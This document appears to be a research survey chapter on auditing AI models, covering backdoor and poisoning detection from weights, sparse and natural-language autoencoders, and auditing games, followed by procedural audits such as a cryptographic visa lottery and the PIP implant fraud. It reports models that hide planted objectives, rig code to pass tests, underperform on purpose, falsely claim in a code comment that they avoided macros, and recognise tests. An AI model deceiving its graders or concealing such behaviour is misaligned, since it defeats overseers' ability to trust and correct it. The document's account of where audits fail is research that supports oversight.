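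*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) found a similar mixture. Opus recognised all 10 untrained networks as untrained and named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. But it often identified the game by finding which parts of the Atari's memory a network relied on, then recalling from published notes what those parts store. In another test, Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to four small control networks so that their shape would not reveal their task. The new shape happened to match that of a well-known lunar landing task, and Opus gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. An auditor examining a new model for a secret fault cannot count on this kind of help from prior knowledge.

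### When the reader can also use code

The most widely reported result of Takehi and colleagues was a repair in which Astra edited 0.016 per cent of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. But Astra did this by writing Python programs to analyse the weights, not by looking at raw numbers, as Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. It could also run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

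The repair made Qwen less likely to repeat itself until it ran out of space to answer, which it had often done before. It did not teach Qwen any mathematics. When Kundu gave Opus the same job with the same number of batches, Opus changed different weights and raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent. Among other things, its edit reduced the probability of the word "Wait" and made Qwen's choice of words more random. The added randomness alone accounted for 28 per cent of the gain. Since both repairs worked, a successful edit does not prove that the editor has found the one place where a fault originates.

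A test closer to an audit used pairs of small language models, each with 270 million weights. One model in each pair was sycophantic. Astra had Python but could not run the models, and it failed to identify the sycophantic one in any of four attempts. When it could also see which words the models attended to in texts Astra had written, it was right for all three pairs. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

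Opus did much better in Kundu's version, identifying the sycophant from the weights in 6 of 6 attempts. Kundu gave it Python and the table that connects the model's internal numbers to words. Opus used these to calculate how strongly each model copies answer labels such as "B", and picked the stronger copier as the sycophant.

This is good evidence that a program can find a behaviour in weights when given a specific behaviour to look for. But Kundu made only three pairs and tried each twice, so the chance of doing as well by guessing is nearer 1 in 8 than 1 in 64. The sycophantic models were also unusually simple. Kundu had trained them to repeat the answer a user suggested, and in about half of the multiple-choice questions that answer was a single letter from A to D. The weights of a chatbot that flatters people in ordinary conversation may contain no such obvious sign.

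### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might one day audit weights for hidden problems, but did not test this. To test it, the Turing group trained small language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned some of them so that a secret keyword would make them write gibberish. Such attacks need surprisingly few poisoned documents. The group gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text, and told it that one of the two was poisoned. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

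The group also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a base model behaves. Of the two harmless adapters, one made the model talk as if to a child and the other made it gloomy. The two malicious adapters made the model lie or run a scam. In a further test, the malicious adapter had a backdoor that made the model insert harmful links or refuse to help only when a keyword appeared. The table gives the results for Astra and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well as Astra by guessing.

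| What the reader had to find | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B (finished runs) | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 | 0.001 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 | 0.17 |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 | 0.01 |
| Backdoored adapter | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two settings | At chance | 0.89 and 0.43 |

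Seven right out of ten is weak evidence, because someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in six. Ten coin-toss guesses between two models can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 120 have exactly seven right answers, 45 have eight, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. That makes 176 ways of getting at least seven right, and 176 ÷ 1,024 is about 0.17.

The calculation also wrongly treats the attempts as independent. All ten runs on the model poisoned throughout training used the same pair of models. If Astra had chosen based on an irrelevant difference between the two, it would have made the same choice every time, with a 50% chance of being right in all ten runs. Similarly, the 32 attempts on malicious adapters reused four adapters in different combinations. The results show that Astra could consistently tell these particular models apart, but not how often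 it would succeed with new ones.

Astra's explanations suggest that it found a real trace of the poisoning. It detected that some special markers, which rarely occur in normal text, had been trained in one model but looked untrained in the other. It identified these markers as the secret keyword, but they had probably appeared in the gibberish that the poisoned model learned to write. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly answered, also wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop writing early.

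No run in any of the tests found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour. Unlike a real auditor, Astra had a clean model for comparison and the information that exactly one of the two models was bad.

### Weight Oracles

Kabra and colleagues tried to detect backdoors without a clean copy of the network. They trained a small language model for this instead of using a general-purpose one. The model, which they call a Weight Oracle, answers questions about a network's weights, such as whether the network has dead units or an unusually strong pathway. They trained it on about 4,400 tiny networks, many of which had deliberate but harmless faults and none of which had a backdoor. They then tested it on 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score for each network.

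The results are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three backdoored networks score 9, 6 and 3, and three clean ones score 5, 2 and 1. The backdoored network scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of a backdoored network with a clean one, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

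The Oracle reached 0.93 on one standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. The table compares the Oracle's results within the mixture with those of a hand-written formula that looks for the usual signs of a backdoor.

| Kind of backdoor | Hand-written formula | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Adjusted to make the weights look normal | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Very faint | 0.45 | 0.77 |
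| Mostly outside the attention part | 0.52 | 0.74 |

On the kind of backdoor it was designed for, the formula was slightly better than the Oracle, but it was no better than guessing on two of the other kinds. The Oracle was more consistent, which matters to an auditor who does not know what an attacker has done.

An AUROC of 0.93 still allows many false alarms. The Oracle caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors but also flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks. Suppose an auditor used it on 1,000 networks, 10 of them with backdoors. It would flag about 9 of the 10 and 198 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

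The Oracle also seems to detect unusual weights rather than work out what a backdoor does. In a separate experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to calculate a tiny network's output, and it was right 99 per cent of the time when ordinary code handled the steps between its calculations. Building an Oracle from parts of this model helped it find the standard backdoors but made it worse at finding the other kinds, and the score on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

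### From a suspicion to a finding

An auditor who learns that a model looks odd can test it harder or ask the developer for its training records. But a model can look odd for harmless reasons, such as an unusual training method. To support a claim about behaviour, an auditor has to say what the model does and when, in enough detail for somebody else to run the model and check. For example, if Astra had named the right keyword, one query would have been enough to confirm it.

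It is also hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has one that something is blocking. This matters because a model that refuses to discuss weapons may still know how to make them. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models 42 tasks involving weights, with numerical tools but strict limits on running the networks. On ten reading tasks where no running was allowed, Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928. But when the tasks depended on distinguishing a missing ability from a blocked one, Opus and two smaller Claude models did about as well as guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse.

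Most of the networks in these studies were also tiny. The Oracle's networks had about 2,000 weights each, so a model with a trillion weights is about 500 million times larger. Kabra and colleagues expect their method to become too computationally demanding beyond a few million weights unless someone can compress the weights without losing the signs of a backdoor.

Printing the weights as text does not help. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight took about 2.6 tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. At the price Kundu paid, $4 per million tokens, reading a trillion weights once would cost about $10 million, and no current model could process them all at once. Even in the Turing group's tests, the readers probably saw only part of each file. Qwen's longest runs read about 10 million tokens, while the two models it compared had 380 million weights in total.

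A reader of large models would therefore need code to search the weights and pick out the parts worth examining, as Opus did when it found the sycophants. Researchers would also have to test this method on many separately trained models, with no clean copy for comparison and no assurance that something is wrong, and against attackers who know how it works. It would have to wrongly flag far fewer than one in five clean models. The Turing group expects programming tools to help. An auditor who has both the weights and the tools will usually be able to run the model as well.

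## Interpretability tools as a form of inspection

An auditor who can run a model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each answer. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input. In the parking meter (network A), nine hours and ten hours both cost £18, but the second hidden unit outputs 0 at nine hours and 1 at ten. This shows that the cap applies only to the longer stay, which can't be seen directly from the bill or the weights.

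*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes observing a network from intervening in it. If an auditor intervenes by forcing the second unit to output 0 at ten hours, the charge rises to £20, which shows that this unit imposes the cap. With either method, the auditor learns only about the inputs they run.

### From activations to labelled features

In a large language model, the activation at one layer for one piece of text is a list of thousands of numbers, each of which takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull the concepts apart. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers build one:

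1. They run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at a chosen layer.
2. They train an encoder to turn each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them 0. Each place in this list is a feature, and the number there is the feature's strength.
3. They train a decoder to rebuild the activation. It stores one pattern of activation per feature, multiplies each pattern by the feature's strength and adds up the results.
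4. They collect the texts on which each feature is strongest, and a person or a language model writes a label for what those texts have in common.

The encoder and decoder learn together by minimising this quantity:

squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The number λ sets the penalty for using features, and a higher value leaves fewer of them active.

In the earlier example of a layer with four units, where units 1 and 2 together mean "Paris", the activation (3, 3, 0, 0) is Paris at strength 3. But (1, 1, 1, 1) could be either Paris and tax or dogs and chess. Both answers rebuild the activation perfectly with a total strength of 2, so training scores them equally, even though only one is right. Barez and colleagues expect this kind of ambiguity in language models, whose features overlap heavily.

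They also list more practical faults. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may never become active. Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers often share fewer than half their features. A narrow feature can take over from a general one, so a feature for "starts with S" stays at 0 on the word "short". An auditor watching a general feature for weapons could miss a particular weapon in the same way.

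Even a well-tuned autoencoder's features describe only an approximate reconstruction of the model's activations. Transcoders, a related tool, imitate a feed-forward part of the model instead of reconstructing an activation. When researchers replaced all the feed-forward parts of an 18-layer model with transcoders that work across layers, the modified model's most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can force an exact match on a single prompt by copying the original's attention patterns and adding corrections, but those corrections cover what the features fail to explain.

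### How far the stand-in follows the model

Ladner and Althoff tested how rewording a sentence affects the features. In their example, the strongest features for one request concern growing a pathogen, so an auditor who relied on them would block it. After a small change in wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the same auditor would allow the request.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the 20 strongest features before each change and the 20 strongest after it. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the score for the worst layer in each of several small models.

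| Model and stand-in | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

A score of 0.05 means that only about two of the 20 features stayed on the list.

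GPT-2's own predictions are also unstable when words are replaced with synonyms, and a faithful reading should change when those predictions do. Low scores could therefore come from a bad stand-in, an unstable model or both.

To separate the two, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification to compare the stand-in directly with the model. They drew a region around the activations that reworded versions of a sentence produce, then calculated a limit on the gap between the stand-in and the model anywhere in that region. At an early layer of GPT-2, the autoencoder was within 1 of the model on every number in the activation, but rewording shifts the model's own activations by about as much. The gap was wider at later layers, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features still mean much. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut its calculated limit by about 90 per cent.

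The certificate holds for every activation in the region, including untested ones. It does not cover sentences outside the region, and it applies to one layer at a time. At the retrained layer, the region was still about five times too small to link the layers into a guarantee for the whole model. A small gap also does not show that the labels are right, or that every concept the model uses has a feature. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to survive rewording.

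### A blind game with a planted objective

An imperfect stand-in may still help an auditor find a problem. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they plant a secret in a model and ask people who do not know the secret to investigate. Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic ran one in 2025.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one was a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these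 biases and to conceal this. An auditor could easily notice that the model adds chocolate to recipes without discovering why.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. This is encouraging for auditing in general, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability tools because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access".

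In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later turned the game into a test for AI agents, which can repeat it as often as researchers like. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the data for incriminating documents.

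However, in their own version of the game, agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The second group tended to assume the fault came from later training and looked there first.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or rigging code to pass tests. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method based on good examples or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting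 method and training method.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Each set included ordinary chat and usually one extra tool. At the end of a run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if a language model judged that any of them described it.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
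|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with many prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of an answer, with many prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tool has the model continue a piece of text instead of answering as a chatbot, which can bring out things it conceals in conversation. A helper model writes the many prompts, and without it the same three black-box methods did no better than chat alone. The gains were concentrated in the models trained on documents. On the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

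The white-box tools had mixed results. On document-trained models with the milder training against confessing, five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference to conversation-trained models with the milder training. Against the stronger training, they lowered success by an average of 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

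Some white-box tools helped a lot in particular cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 runs, because features about governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

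Sheshadri and colleagues call the distance between useful evidence and a successful audit the tool-to-agent gap. Some agents barely used their tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without the helper, they never tried it. Other tools produced false leads. When the agent pushed a model's activations towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it did not have. Even with good evidence, agents did not always think of the right answer, which is much harder than checking whether a clue fits a known one. For the model that rigged code, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

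A more capable investigator might close some of this gap, so these results do not establish the tools' limits. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and co-authors in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The test models may also distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that planting a behaviour often damages a model's ordinary abilities. They studied 19 models using the logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour. It recovered planted behaviours better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge, so a damaged test model can make a tool look worse than it is. Training on documents can instead make a tool look better than it is, because it can leave unnaturally clear traces in the activations.

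### Descriptions in plain English

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the list of features with ordinary sentences. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for a close match, which researchers measure as

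1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

where both errors are average squared errors. Perfect rebuilding scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic has used these descriptions in audits before releasing models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as though the user's first language were Russian. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. This is strong evidence that the tool was useful, because the researchers could check the explanation against the data.

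In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although its written answer never mentioned one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers also found signs of unspoken reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. The paper describes the tool as common in pre-release audits, though its examples all come from Anthropic's audits of its own models.

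The descriptions can also reveal when a model recognises a test, which matters because it may behave better in a test than in use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, even though the model never mentioned being tested. The figure for real conversations with users was below 1 per cent.

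Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this measurement by rewriting 11 sets of tests to be more realistic. In every set, signs of recognition became less common or stayed as common as before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, accepts that such checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But the percentages should not be read as how often the model thinks it is being tested. In one test about blackmail, the descriptions revealed recognition less often than the model's own written reasoning did.

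The most serious weakness is that the descriptions include made-up details. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain those words. An auditor can catch that error by reading the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning this way.

Rebuilding activations accurately does not solve this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an earlier tool whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple classifiers were still better at telling what kind of activation it was. A description can be distinctive enough to identify an activation without being accurate about it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore tests claims one at a time, by measuring how much less accurate the rebuilt activation is without each claim. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues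 tried a similar test, removing true claims reduced accuracy more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims.

Longer training does not reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing found that it improved the rebuilding score but made the descriptions worse at revealing mathematical reasoning and when a book was written. In their tests, Qwen3-8B, a small model, could usually name a book's period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the book's text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. An auditor should therefore check whether a strong model can get the same information by reading the transcript.

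However, the descriptions did help in the game with the hidden objective. When agents had no access to the training data, those with the descriptions found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with less than 3 per cent for those with other tools. The tool that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the invented study as well as on the activations. Descriptions based on that memory would still help an auditor find the objective, but they would be weaker evidence that the model was using this knowledge at that moment.

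### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried this on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They ran each model and its original version on the same text, subtracted one set of activations from the other and turned the difference into English. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

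An auditor may not need a new tool for each fine-tuned model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied tools made for four original models to 12 fine-tuned copies, each with a secret word. The tools' descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text, so an auditor who sampled many positions would probably see it repeatedly.

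These are favourable cases, because training on a single secret changes a model narrowly. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such changes may be easier to find than a problem that emerges gradually from broad training. The comparison also requires an earlier version without the problem, because if the problem was already there, subtracting the activations may remove the evidence.

### Finding something and finding nothing

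A worrying feature or description gives an auditor a hypothesis, and a good way to start testing it is to intervene on the model. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They took the description of an activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt the activation from both descriptions, and added the difference to the running model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that its choice depended on what it represented about the reward. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

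An auditor who has tested a finding in this way, and can also reproduce the behaviour or trace it to training data, may report it as a fault in that version of the model. An auditor who has only a label or a description should report it as a suspicion. Agreement among several tools is weaker evidence than it seems if they were all trained on the same activations.

How much a clean audit tells us depends on how often the audit finds a problem when there is one. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. Suppose that an audit has this success rate and never raises a false alarm, and that 10 of every 100 models have a hidden behaviour. The audit would catch about two of those ten and pass the other eight along with the 90 models that have no hidden behaviour. A pass would lower the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour only from 10 per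 cent to about 8 per cent.

Repeating the audit could help. If each run had a 15 per cent chance of success and the runs were independent, ten runs would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding the problem (1 − 0.85¹⁰). But repeated runs can all miss the same things. In the game with the hidden objective, descriptions from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, while descriptions from a layer two thirds of the way through did not. An auditor who read only the later layer could miss the bias each time, even over many runs.

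Auditors can estimate how likely they are to catch a fault by testing their procedure on models with known faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's whole pre-release audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained these models to conceal the sabotage, so the result is evidence that the audit would catch open sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

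## What it means to audit a procedure

An auditor who cannot predict a model's behavior from its weights or activations can still ask how the developer made the model. Evidence about a procedure can be very strong. For example, a government department can prove that it ran a lottery by fixed rules without showing anyone the program or the entries. But people usually want to know about the product, and a sound procedure supports a conclusion about it only if the procedure reliably gives good results.

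### Rules fixed beforehand

A tax office has what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity if it chooses every return it checks by the same announced rule, so that no official can pick a neighbour's return on a whim. The office can meet this standard even if the rule is a bad one.

Legal scholars had long argued that automated decisions need more transparency, but Kroll and colleagues reply that publishing the source code, the obvious way to provide it, is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even clear code does not show which program produced a particular decision. Many US jurisdictions, for example, require certified voting software, but officials have often installed newer, uncertified versions to get fixes or features, so the certified code was not the code in use. Publication can also do harm, since tax cheats could use the code to avoid being selected for an audit. Publication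 is often unnecessary because cryptography offers other ways to prove that a rule was followed.

### A lottery that nobody can check

Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which grants permanent resident visas to 50,000 people a year, mostly from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth and puts each group in random order. It then uses a formula in the law to decide how many to take from the top of each list, and screens the winners. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. In 2012, the State Department first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management.

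If the department published its program, readers could confirm that it shuffles the applicants, but they could not repeat the shuffle. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, which may derive them from the time of day, network activity or mouse movements, as Kroll explains. A second run would give different winners, so nobody could check that the announced winners came from the program.

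An official could also run the program repeatedly and keep the draw they liked best. If the official's friend has a 1 in 100 chance of winning each draw, the chance of at least one win in 500 draws is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

Publishing the applications would breach the applicants' privacy. The department could publish numbers instead of names, but officials could then decide after the draw which number belonged to whom.

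### Commitments and a fair seed

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The department adds a long random number, the opening key, to a file and publishes the hash of the two together. Later it reveals the file and the key, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The department cannot swap the file, because finding another file and key with the same hash is infeasible. The random key also prevents outsiders from working out the contents from the hash. If the file contained only "yes" or "no" and was hashed without a key, they could hash both words and see which one matched.

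A commitment does not stop the department from committing to a meaningless file or refusing to reveal the file later. Observers would then know that something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the department and assume the worst about the missing file.

To make the draw repeatable, the department can replace the operating system's random numbers with a seed, a short random value that the program uses to calculate all the others. Anyone with the seed and the other inputs can then repeat the draw exactly. However, officials could control who wins if they were allowed to choose the seed.

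Suppose, for simplicity, that the seed is a single digit. The department secretly picks 7 and publishes a commitment to it. A public draw then produces 5, and the seed is 2, the last digit of their sum. The department cannot steer the result because it fixed its number before the draw, and the people running the draw cannot because they do not know that number. Keeping the number secret matters because physical draws can be rigged, for instance by chilling some of the balls and picking out the cold ones. The seed is fair unless both sides cheat together. The department must also fix the order of the applications before the draw, or it could move a friend into a lucky position after learning the seed.

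### Zero-knowledge proofs

A court could now open everything and rerun the lottery, but the public still could not, because the applications are private. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Alice wants to prove to Bob that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, without revealing her colouring.

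1. Alice swaps the three colours around at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and publishes a separate commitment to each country's colour.
2. Bob picks a border.
3. Alice opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and Bob checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, and Alice makes a new random swap each time.

Bob learns nothing about the colouring because in each round he sees only two different colours chosen at random. If Alice has no valid colouring, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides, so on a map with 100 borders Bob has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching her in each round. Her chance of going uncaught for 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

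Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in the 1980s that this method also works for many claims that have nothing to do with maps. A computer can translate a claim such as "this sealed program, run on these sealed applications, gives these winners" into a colouring puzzle that Alice can solve only if she has files that make the claim true. Newer kinds of proof are much shorter and need no exchange of questions, though Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that they can be inefficient for some uses.

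The redesigned lottery would work like this:

1. Before anyone applies, the department publishes commitments to its program and to its own secret random number.
2. When applications close, it publishes commitments to all of them in a fixed order.
3. A public draw supplies the rest of the seed.
4. The department runs the program and publishes the winners, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applications and seed produced them.

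Anyone can check the proof. If an applicant challenges the result, a court can order the department to open the commitments and can check whether the program follows immigration law. Reading the source code is still useful, but the court can do it without publishing the code.

The proof covers every application on the list but does not show that a real person submitted each one, so an official could add invented applicants and give their winning places to anyone. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to methods from secure electronic voting that could help.

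### Three kinds of procedural audit

People use the term "procedural audit" for at least three different checks, which can go wrong in different ways.

| Kind of check | What it examines | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a computation | Whether a stated program, run on stated inputs, gave a stated result | The inputs may be false, or the program may apply a bad rule |
| Evidence of production | Records, samples and measurements from the making of a particular product | Someone may have forged the records, left things out or recorded a different batch |
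| Review of a management system | Whether an organisation has suitable written procedures, trained staff and internal checks, and uses them | Staff may follow the procedures only during visits, or the procedures may not give a good product |

Auditing an AI model by procedure might involve a proof that a training program turned certain data into certain weights, the logs of the training run, and a review of how the company decides whether to release a model. A company could pass the review even if its model wasn't trained the way the logs describe. Even a flawless proof of the training run would not show that the company tested the model before releasing it.

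### From the procedure to the product

An argument from a procedure to a product has two premises:

1. Compliance: the maker followed the procedure.
2. Reliability: the procedure reliably gives products with the desired property.

A product probably has a given property if its maker followed a procedure that reliably produces that property. A procedural audit checks whether the maker followed the procedure, but the procedure's reliability needs separate evidence. For example, a dairy can pasteurise milk by heating it to 72°C for 15 seconds. The dairy's temperature log is evidence that it followed this procedure, and laboratory measurements of how many bacteria survive the treatment are evidence that the procedure works.

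The visa lottery is unusual because the reliability of its procedure hardly needs evidence. A draw is fair if it follows fair rules, and nobody could tell a fair draw from a rigged one by examining the winners. The safety of milk, by contrast, depends on what is in it.

Better evidence of compliance cannot make up for an unreliable procedure. Suppose an auditor is 95 per cent sure that the maker followed the procedure, and the procedure works 90 per cent of the time. The auditor can then be only about 86 per cent confident in the product (0.95 × 0.9), ignoring the chance that it turned out well even though the maker didn't follow the procedure. A perfect compliance audit would raise this only to 90 per cent.

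A track record can be evidence of reliability if the maker uses the same procedure each time and has a good test for the property. If 300 products in a row pass, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If five in a row pass, the same reasoning rules out only failure rates above about 45 per cent.

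### Industrial silicone behind a valid certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that carried the CE mark, which medical devices needed to be sold in the European Union. To get the mark, PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check such devices. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997. In 2004 it certified the implant's design, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil.

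EU law required a quality system that would ensure safe products. Notified bodies had to presume that a system met this requirement if it followed the relevant standards, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. The law therefore largely assumed that a compliant system was reliable and left TÜV to check compliance.

PIP did not comply. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, dated PIP's use of an unapproved gel to October 2002. PIP put industrial-grade gel in 75 per cent of its implants and saved millions of euros, according to AFP's *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (2013). Surgeons began reporting an unusual number of ruptures, and French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. TÜV had announced all eight of its visits to PIP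 between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel when they knew auditors were coming.

They deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's database, but did not invent purchases of the approved gel, Nusil. In 2004, PIP made about 20,000 of these implants, as many as in the previous three years combined, but bought no Nusil gel. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP would have needed six tonnes of it.

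Courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV should have noticed the fraud. TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many materials, separate this implant from PIP's other products, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It also argued that the reported rupture rate had stayed at about 0.04 per cent from 2002 to 2007, in line with other makers' implants. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants, and that the criminal courts treated it as a victim of the fraud.

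In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to stay alert and take all necessary steps if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, adds that notified bodies are there to protect the end users of devices, but that national law determines when these bodies must pay compensation.

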